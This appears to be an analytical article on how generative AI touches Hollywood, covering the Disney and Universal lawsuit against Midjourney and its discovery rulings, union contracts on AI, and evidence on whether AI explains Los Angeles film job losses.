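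Midjourney also accuses the studios of contradicting themselves. It says they "cannot have it both ways", because many of their employees and creative partners, including effects companies, use Midjourney professionally and for the studios' benefit. Midjourney adds that it has reason to believe the studios have developed or used other models trained on publicly available material.

Midjourney's evidence includes dozens of subscribers with Disney and Universal email addresses, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its Next Steps* (2025). Cartoon Brew reported that the alleged uses included concept art, set design and trying out ideas.

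Midjourney knows who its customers are, so it is probably right that some studio staff subscribe. But dozens of people are a tiny share of the workforce at two companies this large, and an email address doesn't show whether the employer approved or paid. Suppose an artist on the lighthouse film uses Midjourney to try out shapes for the tower. If a manager approved the subscription, the studio is paying a company it accuses of piracy. If nobody at the studio knew, the artist may have broken company policy, but the studio hasn't contradicted itself.

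Midjourney therefore asked the court to make the studios hand over their records.

### The dispute over the studios' AI records

On 15 June 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin gave Midjourney only part of what it asked for. The law professor Tushnet describes the order in detail in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*.

The studios must produce enough documents to show whether they have approved using generative AI to make images or video for consumers that feature the characters and films in the case. They must also produce enough documents about any model they have trained, or considered training, for that purpose, including the sources of its training data. They don't have to produce records about generative AI that isn't intended for consumers.

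The order leaves out much of the work in the job postings. It would cover a finished shot of Darth Vader made with generative AI. It probably wouldn't cover a concept painting of him that only the director sees, although concept art is one of the uses Midjourney complained about. It also wouldn't cover Skywalker Sound's voice models, because it concerns images and video. Netflix and Amazon don't have to produce anything under it.

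Richlin's main reason was that fair use depends on what the defendant did with the plaintiff's work. Midjourney had argued that if the studios were training similar models on similar public data, they were conceding that such models make something new. Richlin replied that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Tushnet was sceptical because a studio training an image generator would seem to have the same purpose as Midjourney, with the only difference being who did the training.

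Midjourney also relied on "unclean hands", a rule that can stop a plaintiff from winning because of the plaintiff's own misconduct. Courts seldom apply it. The misconduct must be serious, be directly related to the case, and have injured the defendant. A studio that trained a model on a photographer's pictures might have wronged the photographer, but it is hard to see how that would have injured Midjourney.

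Richlin also refused to make the studios reveal the requests that their lawyers had typed into Midjourney but left out of the complaint, treating them as protected preparation for a lawsuit. Those requests could have helped show how readily Midjourney produces a character such as a Minion, whether on the second try or the five-hundredth. Tushnet thought the ruling would make this harder to investigate. But the case also involves tens of millions of subscribers' requests connected with the studios' works, and the two sides were working out how to sample them. A good sample would be better evidence than the lawyers' requests.

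On 29 June, Midjourney asked the district judge, John A. Kronstadt, to review the order. It argued that there was no basis for treating public and internal uses differently, according to Mealey's *Midjourney Urges 2nd Look At Movie Industry AI Use Discovery Ruling* (2026). It also said that if the studios trained models on other people's copyrighted works, that would be strong evidence that the industry considers the practice fair. David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer, had earlier called Midjourney's demands a "fishing expedition".

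Kronstadt seemed more receptive than Richlin. At a hearing on 17 August he questioned the limits on the studios' records and suggested that their use of copyrighted works could bear on licensing markets, according to the Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026). This is presumably relevant to market harm. If the studios pay other owners for training data, that suggests a market exists and that Midjourney avoided paying into it, but Midjourney can more easily argue that there is no such market if the studios take the data for free. The studios' conduct could therefore affect the outcome whether or not they are hypocrites.

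Kronstadt doesn't appear to have ruled on the request yet. A hearing on 23 November was about a separate issue, the studios' claim that Midjourney encouraged its users to infringe. Midjourney argued that a Supreme Court decision in March ruled out this claim. That decision, in a case involving the cable company Cox, limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios replied that a company can still be liable if it intentionally promotes infringement, according to *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* (Moreno, 2026). Kronstadt indicated that he was inclined to let the studios pursue the claim (Clough, 2026). He doubted that the written claims alone were enough to settle a dispute about how Midjourney's public gallery works.

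Midjourney has to disclose far more than the studios do. Under an order of 29 September, it must copy all the images and video used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image and video data* (2026). The lawsuit will therefore probably reveal much more about how Midjourney trained its models than about how Disney uses AI. Some imbalance is normal, since the case is about Midjourney's copying.

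### Disney's abandoned investment in OpenAI

Disney showed most clearly what it will accept from AI companies in late 2025, when it announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI while it was suing Midjourney. The deal would have brought hundreds of Disney characters to Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The plan collapsed in 2026 after Sora shut down, according to Gizmodo's *Midjourney Thinks Hollywood Should Fess Up About Using AI*. Disney said it would still work with AI companies and wanted technology that "respect[s] IP and the rights of creators".

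Disney was willing to let the public generate videos of its characters, which is close to what it wants Midjourney to stop, but OpenAI had Disney's permission. This fits the complaint, in which Disney and Universal say only they may build a business around their characters or otherwise commercialise them.

The deal also suggests that Disney puts a price on such uses, which could help it show that Midjourney harmed a real market. But a licence to show characters in users' videos isn't necessarily a licence to train on films, so the deal is weaker evidence for the training claim. And because the deal fell through, nobody knows how much it would have been worth.

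### What performers object to

Performers have a different complaint. A studio that owns a film can license its characters to an AI company and be content with the result, but the actor whose face or voice appears in the film may object to it.

A person can refuse to let a studio make a digital replica of them, or agree for a fee. Consent is harder to apply to synthetic performers. If a studio generates a lighthouse keeper who resembles nobody, it has no one to ask for permission, but an actor who might have played the part still loses the job.

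SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a four-year contract in June 2026 that, according to the Los Angeles Times, has special protections against synthetic performers. The union also supports a proposed federal law that, as the newspaper describes it, would protect people from unauthorised digital replicas. The law would do little about a synthetic character that copies no one, so the contract matters more there. But the contract binds only the employers who sign it, while a federal law could also apply to a stranger who clones an actor's voice at home.

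Since 2023, when AI was a central issue in the strikes, studios have met the union twice a year to report confidentially on their AI activities. A person familiar with the discussions told the newspaper that the studios say they aren't yet using AI that would entirely replace humans. The union says it has no evidence that anyone is using generative AI to create performances, and studios have to notify it if they do.

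This is better evidence than the absence of job postings for AI actors, because it concerns use rather than hiring. It still depends heavily on what the studios choose to report. "Entirely replace" is also narrow. A studio could put a star's face on a stunt double, or give her voice to a Spanish actor, and truthfully say a human performed the scene. Netflix's AI-made football fans in *Brasil 70* are a harder case, since no human performed them. But they may not count as a "performance", and a Brazilian series may not come under the US contract.

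Some performers who campaign on AI also use it. Natasha Lyonne helped launch a coalition of 18 entertainment workers to defend creators' rights, and she has announced a film made partly with what she calls "ethical" AI. Snow reports that this drew an angry reaction online. The two are compatible if she objects to how companies obtain training material. Other stars are seeking legal control over copies of themselves. Matthew McConaughey filed trademark applications in January for his image, video and audio likeness, and Taylor Swift later applied to register two voice clips and a stage image. Nobody has yet tested this use of trademark law in court.

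### What writers agreed in 2026

The Writers Guild ratified a four-year contract in April. The studios agreed to keep meeting the guild about AI and to notify it when they license writers' work for training. The guild dropped its demand that the studios pay writers for that training. Snow reports that it concentrated instead on its health fund, which had a deficit of about $200 million.

In American film, the studio usually owns the copyright in a script it commissions. If it licensed the script to an AI company, the studio would receive the fee and the guild would receive a notice. The studio would see this as respecting copyright, because the owner gave permission. The screenwriter may see little difference between an AI company that takes a script without paying anyone and one that pays only the studio.

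The studios and the writers both oppose unlicensed training, but they disagree about who should be paid when training is licensed. So when Disney defends "the rights of creators", it may not be defending what the people who write its films want.

### What Los Angeles residents expect

Outside the unions and the courts, much of the concern is about jobs. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* reports a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents conducted from 20 February to 10 May 2026. Among entertainment workers, 59% expected AI to eliminate more jobs like theirs than it would create, compared with 36% of workers in other industries. Entertainment workers put the risk of losing their own job to AI within five years at 30%, and other workers at 21%.

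The answers about AI and jobs come from another project, the Understanding America Study, which many of the 2026 survey's respondents had taken a year earlier. The researchers combined the two sets of answers. The figures on AI and jobs therefore describe opinion in about 2025, before the new union contracts and before Disney announced its deal with OpenAI.

The center doesn't give the number of entertainment workers in the sample. If there were only 50, the 59% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so relying on the exact figure would be risky. The 23-point gap would still be too large to explain by chance, assuming that several hundred people from other industries also answered.

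The result also reflects what respondents expect from AI, not whether they oppose it. An editor can expect AI to eliminate editing jobs but still use it every day and have no view on whether Midjourney broke the law. "Entertainment" in the survey includes film, television, radio and games, and some of the respondents may work for the studios that are hiring. The survey doesn't measure whether audiences would avoid a film made with AI.

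A licence does little for these workers. A studio that trained an editing model only on films it owned would meet its own standard for respecting copyright, but an assistant editor might still lose her job.

### Suing over training while buying a trained tool

The studios' defence is that they oppose unlicensed copying, not AI, so they can sue Midjourney and hire AI staff without contradiction. This is right for much of the work in the postings. A model that predicts ticket sales from a studio's own records doesn't take anything from another film-maker. Neither does a voice model at Skywalker Sound, if Lucasfilm owns or has licensed the recordings. Disney's content-security staff work partly to protect its films, which is also the lawsuit's aim.

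The defence is weakest when a studio buys a general image or video generator, because the generator, unlike the publisher's photocopier, may be built from other people's work. Suppose Disney uses one to create the sea behind the lighthouse keeper, and the supplier trained it without licences on billions of pictures from the web, including a photographer's seascapes. Disney is arguing in court that Midjourney broke the law by training on Disney's works without a licence. If that training was wrong, it is hard to see why training on the photographer's pictures would be acceptable.

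The studios' lawsuit objects to the pictures Midjourney produces, but it also claims that the training was unlawful in itself, and Singer told the court that the studios want Midjourney "to stop copying their movies and TV shows". So it would not be enough for Disney to reply that its real objection is to pictures of its characters, and that an anonymous stretch of sea copies nobody.

A better reply is that fair use depends on the circumstances. Two companies could train on the same images, and a court could still treat them differently if one sells pictures of Darth Vader and the other sells software that traces actors' outlines. The outline software doesn't compete with anyone's pictures. But a generator that makes seascapes competes with the photographer, much as Disney says Midjourney competes with Disney. The reply therefore applies to some of the tools a studio might buy, but not to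 the seascape generator.

Disney could also point out that the supplier did the copying. That might protect Disney in court, but it wouldn't make its position much more consistent, because it would be paying for the results of a practice it calls infringement. The safeguards that the studios want from Midjourney wouldn't solve the problem either, because blocking requests for Darth Vader protects Disney's character but does nothing for the photographer whose work is in the training data.

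The only complete answer is to use tools trained on material that the studio or the supplier owns or has licensed. Midjourney says every leading generative model had to train on billions of publicly available images, though it has an interest in saying so. If it is even mostly right, a studio that applied its own argument strictly would have few good image generators to choose from.

The planned OpenAI deal suggests that Disney wasn't applying the argument so strictly. When Disney announced it, The New York Times and other copyright owners were suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission. Disney had arranged a licence for its own characters and was prepared to invest $1 billion in OpenAI while those claims were unresolved. That is consistent with protecting Disney's own property, but hard to reconcile with a general principle that AI companies must pay for what they train on.

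Even a clear inconsistency wouldn't invalidate Disney's case against Midjourney, though it would weaken the company's claim to be defending creators in general.

The job postings don't show whether Disney is in this position. Its advertisement for a production innovation technologist lists experience with LoRA, a method for adapting an existing model. If Disney trained the original model on its own films, there is no conflict with the lawsuit. If it started from another company's model, whether there is a conflict depends on what that company trained it on.

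## What AI hiring means for film and television jobs

The Los Angeles Times survey's count of job postings is some evidence that AI creates work at the studios and changes the skills they ask for. It can't test whether AI eliminates other jobs, because companies don't advertise the jobs they have decided to do without.

Suppose an effects company needs six artists instead of ten for a film about a lighthouse keeper, because software now traces the keeper's outline. The other four artists lose several months' work, but this loss doesn't appear in any job posting. The survey could have found the same 30 AI-linked postings whether AI had eliminated no film jobs or thousands.

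The postings are better evidence that AI creates jobs, though a new job doesn't always raise total employment. Netflix's job for a generative workflows manager didn't exist a year earlier. If Netflix pays for it by leaving another executive's job empty, AI will have created a job without increasing Netflix's headcount.

The evidence on skills is mixed. Disney wants its production innovation technologist to know compositing, a long-established skill, and to be able to adapt AI models, but its effects supervisor in Vancouver doesn't need to know anything about AI.

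Job postings also don't show the skills people learn without changing jobs. Justin Trevor Winters, a screenwriter and professor at Loyola Marymount University, used ChatGPT soon after its 2022 release to improve the logline, or short pitch summary, of a Popeye project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood warned young screenwriters about AI* (2026). The project sold within weeks, and Winters taught the method to his students. Dara Resnik, a television writer who teaches at the University of Southern California, uses AI to brainstorm her own projects but not for work she is hired to write.

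### Thirty postings and 6,700 lost jobs

Los Angeles County's film and sound recording industry lost 6,700 jobs in the year to May 2026, according to California's Employment Development Department. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* reported the figure alongside claims that AI can cut the cost of animation by up to 90%. The department doesn't record why the jobs disappeared.

The 30 AI-linked postings equal about 0.45% of the net loss of 6,700 jobs. The comparison is rough because the postings were counted on one day, while the job loss is measured over a year. Some of the postings may also be outside Los Angeles, since Disney advertises film jobs in London and Vancouver, and Pixar is near San Francisco.

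A year of AI hiring would be a fairer comparison. If the studios always had 30 AI-linked postings open and each stayed up for 30 days, they would publish about 365 a year. Even if every posting led to a new job in Los Angeles, the studios would add only one AI job for about every 18 net jobs the industry lost.

The loss varies a good deal by month. In April 2026 the industry had 97,400 jobs, only 2,200 fewer than a year earlier, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Job levels are down 8,100 over the year* (2026). It had lost 4,000 since March. The May figure is plausible because the county's whole Information sector, which is mostly film, lost another 3,300 jobs that month, as MyNewsLA (2026) reported.

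The 6,700 figure is easy to confuse with an identical one from the California Employment Development Department. The department's *Nonfarm employment down 3,400 over the month* (2026) reports that the county's entire nonfarm economy lost 6,700 jobs in the year to December 2025. Film and sound recording accounted for only 400 of those, though the department has since revised its data.

### Streaming, tax credits, strikes and mergers

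The long decline is much larger than any of these yearly changes. The county averaged 92,454 film and television payroll jobs in 2025, 36.3% below the 2022 peak and 21.3% below 2019, according to a county analysis described in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). Those percentages imply about 117,000 jobs in 2019 and 145,000 at the peak, so a little over half of the loss since 2022 reversed the growth of the previous three years.

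Streaming services caused much of that growth by ordering more programmes to attract subscribers. US production of streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, then fell to 414 in 2025. Los Angeles County's share fell from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025, which works out to about 90 series in 2019 and 98 in 2025. If the county had kept its 2019 share, it would have made about 143 in 2025.

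Film production in the county fell even more, by 52% between 2019 and 2025. More than three-quarters of that decline came from lost market share, meaning producers made the films elsewhere.

Producers were moving work out of the United States long before generative AI. The US share of the major studios' film spending fell from 74% to 42% over 25 years, according to an EY report summarised in Infobae's *Hollywood pierde la mitad de su producción* (2026). Total spending grew from $3 billion to $7 billion a year, so the amount spent in the United States still rose, from about $2.2 billion to $2.9 billion before adjusting for inflation. The shift was greatest among the 25 most expensive films each year, where the US share fell to 34%. Films of that size account for half of crew employment. Entertainment unions commissioned the report while asking for a federal tax credit, so they had an interest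 in blaming foreign incentives.

California has tried to bring production back by raising the annual limit on its tax credits from $330 million to $750 million, according to TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*. CBS News' *Hollywood movie and TV shoot days drop 16% compared to 2024* (2026) reported that shoot days in Los Angeles still fell more than 16% in 2025, although 119 projects had won credits since July. But by May 2026, Luminate (2026) was reporting that shoot days had risen nearly 11%. If filming continues to recover but jobs don't, AI will become a more plausible cause of the lost jobs.

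The 2023 strikes also lowered the employment figures, partly because the state's payroll count leaves out people on strike. The strikes delayed productions too, and TheWrap cites their lingering effects as one reason Los Angeles completed only 157 scripted projects in 2024, down from 228 in 2022. But the strikes had been over for a year and a half by May 2025, so they are a poor explanation for the 6,700 jobs lost after that.

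The merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. is too recent to explain much of that loss. The county's consultants identified 2,495 jobs in Greater Los Angeles as potentially at risk, many of them in corporate and technology departments. Officials said the figure wasn't a forecast of layoffs, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press (2026). If those jobs disappear, it may be hard to separate the effect of Skydance's AI tools from that of the merger.

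Crews mostly work project by project and don't get their jobs through studio postings, so a rough way to look for AI's effect on them is to compare their hours with the number of productions. If AI were sharply reducing crew work on each film, total hours should fall faster than the number of productions. Crew members worked 36% fewer hours in 2025 than in 2022, according to union figures in Financial Express' *Hollywood layoffs incoming*. US productions with budgets of at least $40 million fell 37%, from 251 in 2021 to 159 in 2025. Hours per production therefore seem to have changed little.

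The two figures have different starting years, and the union's members also work on cheaper productions. A big loss of work among a small group, such as assistant editors, could be too small to notice in the total. But the comparison shows no sign that AI has caused a large reduction in crew work.

### Film compared with live entertainment

The best argument for blaming AI comes from the pattern of losses across creative industries. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, the economics writer Politano (2026) found that these industries had lost more than 200,000 US jobs in four years. Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of all jobs in that sector, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Every part of the digital arts was losing jobs, while in-person entertainment was still growing.

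This is what we would expect if AI were replacing creative workers, because a model can produce an illustration or a film background but can't play the drums on stage.

The other causes would produce much the same pattern. Film shoots can move to countries like Hungary more easily than live theatre, which depends on a local audience. Free videos on social media compete more directly with television than with concerts. Politano acknowledges these explanations and says it is extremely difficult to prove how many jobs AI has eliminated. Media companies make this harder by keeping quiet about AI, partly to protect the legal basis for their copyrights.

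The timing also casts doubt on AI as the main cause, because losses should have grown as the tools improved. Generative AI improved enormously over those four years, yet creative industries lost jobs at a fairly steady rate of about 50,000 a year. Politano does report some acceleration in recent months, so AI may be a larger cause in 2026 than it was in 2023. Manfredi (2026) reports in *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* that the national film and sound recording industry lost 3,600 jobs in June 2026, but one month is too short to show a trend.

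Politano's article doesn't separate project crews from permanent staff. If a studio lays off an accountant and a production hires one fewer carpenter, both count as lost film jobs, even though AI is much more likely to have affected the accountant.

### Whether the jobs most exposed to AI are disappearing

A stronger test would compare job losses across occupations. If AI is eliminating creative jobs, the biggest losses should be in the occupations whose tasks it does best. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) tried this comparison with three published measures of exposure to AI. One estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that large language models could substantially automate, another is based on the occupation's main activities, and the third compares the abilities it requires with what AI can do.

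Otis College found that the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI had grown faster than the rest of the economy since 2022. Writers, artists and software developers gained jobs, while actors and dancers lost them. The college concluded that AI "is not responsible" for California's creative job losses.

That conclusion is too strong because the exposure measures date from 2021 to 2024, before video generators were very useful in film, and one of them covers only language models. Actors score lower than writers on these measures, but background actors might otherwise have played the AI-made football fans in *Brasil 70*.

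The most exposed group also includes occupations that have little to do with film. A group of 90 software developers and 10 screenwriters, for example, would still grow by 2.5% if the number of developers rose by 5% and two screenwriters lost their jobs.

Otis College's figures for occupations come from a national household survey, so they don't show what happened to screenwriters in Los Angeles. For industries, it used payroll records, which cover crew members while they are on a production's payroll but leave out the self-employed. In those records, California lost about 114,000 creative jobs between late 2022 and 2025, or about 14%. Jobs in film, television and sound fell by 29.6%.

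Otis College then used a method called shift-share analysis to separate California's problems from national ones. For each industry, the method divides the change in jobs into three parts:

change = *E* × *g* + *E* × (*i* − *g*) + *E* × (*c* − *i*)

*E* is the number of jobs at the start, *g* is the growth rate of all US employment, *i* is the industry's national growth rate, and *c* is its growth rate in California. Suppose an industry starts with 100 jobs in California. If US employment grows by 4% while the industry shrinks by 10% nationally and 20% in California, the three parts are +4, −14 and −10 jobs, and the last is the loss specific to California.

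By this method, California lost 57,000 more creative jobs than national trends would predict, half of its total loss. The college did not find that industries more exposed to AI tended to do worse in California than elsewhere, which is evidence against the idea that California firms replaced workers with AI faster than other firms did.

But the test can't rule out that AI eliminated film jobs at the same rate everywhere, because that loss would appear in the industry's national trend, not in the part specific to California. The 57,000 figure is also hard to reconcile with the college's figures for individual sectors. The college lists the four largest California-specific losses, which range from 4,000 to 4,500 jobs. Even if the other five sectors had each lost 4,000, the total would be only about 37,000.

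The college's interviews with more than 20 creative workers give a better idea of how AI affects jobs. Nobody described AI replacing a whole role. It was reliable only at narrow tasks with an obvious right answer, such as removing a wire from a shot or logging footage. On one high-profile television production, 15 artists were fixing AI's mistakes, and the owner of an effects company said paying them cancelled out the savings.

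More worryingly, one video editor said their team no longer had money for an assistant and that someone had suggested AI tools instead. AI may have replaced the assistant, or the budget may have fallen first and the tools were an excuse. Another editor hid their use of AI for fear of seeming expendable. If this is common, employers may not know how much of their staff's work AI already does.

Otis College chose fields where AI was most likely to matter, such as visual effects and editing. It didn't interview carpenters, camera assistants or others who work mainly on set, so its interviews provide little evidence about the largest group of project workers. A separate annual report from Otis College (2026) found that the number of creative workers in California grew by 2.1% in 2025 while creative industries cut support roles. AI could be taking over some routine support work, but fewer productions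 would also mean fewer support jobs.

### Whether companies that use AI advertise fewer jobs

Economists at the Federal Reserve looked for AI's effect in job postings themselves. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, published in March, used Lightcast data from September 2023 to November 2025. They asked whether companies advertised fewer jobs after they or their industry took up AI. In simplified form, their model was:

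log(new postings) = *β* × earlier AI adoption + other factors

A negative *β* would mean that more AI adoption is followed by fewer postings. The other factors include an adjustment for each month, which removes the effect of a general hiring slowdown. Liu and Webber measured adoption 1, 3, 6 and 12 months before the postings because nobody knows how long AI takes to affect hiring.

The first test measured adoption by industry, using a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they use AI. Across 72 industries, most estimates were slightly positive and few were statistically significant. They weren't very precise. At a lag of six months, the estimate of *β* was −0.03 with a standard error of 0.19. For an industry where 10% of businesses use AI, that is consistent with anything from a 4% fall in postings to a 3% rise.

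The second, more precise test covered more than a million firms and measured AI adoption by the share of a firm's earlier postings that asked for AI skills. The relationship between adoption and postings was positive after one month and almost exactly zero after twelve. Even if AI caused the whole increase, it would have raised postings by only 0.04% to 0.13%. Liu and Webber regard an increase that small as no effect, and they don't claim that AI caused it.

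The economists' result is good evidence that AI adopters weren't cutting their overall hiring by the end of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about particular jobs, because they counted total postings, not postings for each occupation. A studio that stopped advertising for 20 junior editors and advertised for 20 AI engineers instead would show no change in total postings. The economists acknowledge this and cite earlier research in which workplaces more exposed to AI reduced hiring for non-AI jobs.

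Project crews are an even bigger gap for film. Lightcast's data covers only online postings, so it would miss most of these jobs. A studio could make five fewer films a year and leave 2,000 people without work while still advertising for the same number of lawyers and accountants.

Newer research is less reassuring. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith analysed millions of online postings in Texas and found that generative AI is changing demand for workers there. Two-thirds of Texas firms in a May 2026 survey used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. These results aren't about film, but they suggest that the Federal Reserve economists' data may have ended just before the effects became visible.

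### AI work outside the studios

Some film workers already do AI work that a survey of seven studios would miss. TrueShort, a start-up in Culver City, makes true-crime shows entirely with generative AI and employs about 45 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Culver City is quietly emerging as a new mecca* (2026). About three-quarters of them, or roughly 34 people, are creative staff, including film-makers, editors, sound designers and composers. That is more than the number of AI-linked postings the newspaper found at all seven studios.

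AI jobs may replace others. A ten-minute episode from TrueShort, an AI company, costs about $10,000 and takes about ten days to make. An editor or composer can work on it, but a fully generated show doesn't need a camera crew or set builders. It takes work from them only if someone would have paid to film the same story. At a Culver City job fair in October 2026, TrueShort and other AI companies encouraged out-of-work creatives to join them.

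Writers and editors can also find work training AI models. AI developers, often through outside contractors, pay specialists by the hour or by the task. A screenwriter might write a scene for a model to learn from, or read two scenes by the model and choose the better one. Engineers can use thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which scene people will prefer. They then adjust the first model to produce scenes that the second one rates highly. An editor could compare two cuts of a scene or describe what happens in a clip.

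This work can help someone pay the rent between productions, but it is a poor substitute for a union job. If each 40-minute task pays $20, a writer earns $30 an hour, but only $360 a week if there are just 12 hours of tasks. The work usually comes with no contribution to a health or pension fund. The writer may also be helping to improve a tool that producers could later use instead of hiring writers.

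Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of Hollywood workers who train AI models, and most official figures would miss or misclassify them. Payroll data leave out self-employed contractors, so they no longer include a screenwriter who leaves a television staff to train models on contract. In a household survey, the same person could describe the work as writing and be counted as an employed writer. Some of the growth in writing jobs that Otis College found could therefore come from people who no longer write for film or television.

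### Who could move into the advertised jobs

Visual effects artists are best placed to apply. An experienced compositor who has learned to adapt AI models could be a strong candidate for Disney's production innovation job or Netflix's compositing job. Someone earlier in their career could apply for InterPositive's inference job, which requires only four years' experience.

Producers and production executives might qualify for the management jobs at Amazon and Netflix, although Netflix's requires 15 years' experience.

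Most of the other jobs, such as Pixar's research posts, suit people from outside film production. A sound editor would need data engineering experience for Skywalker Sound's data job. A security engineer from a bank may be a better candidate for Disney's content-security team than anyone who has worked on a film set. The survey found no AI-linked jobs that would obviously suit a carpenter, a costume maker or an actor.

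Film students who learn AI early may not have much of an advantage, because the AI jobs at studios require years of experience. Otis College warns that AI could reduce the number of assistant editors, junior compositors and production assistants, though this isn't yet happening widely. If it does, fewer people will be able to gain the seven years of senior experience that Disney wants for its technologist job.
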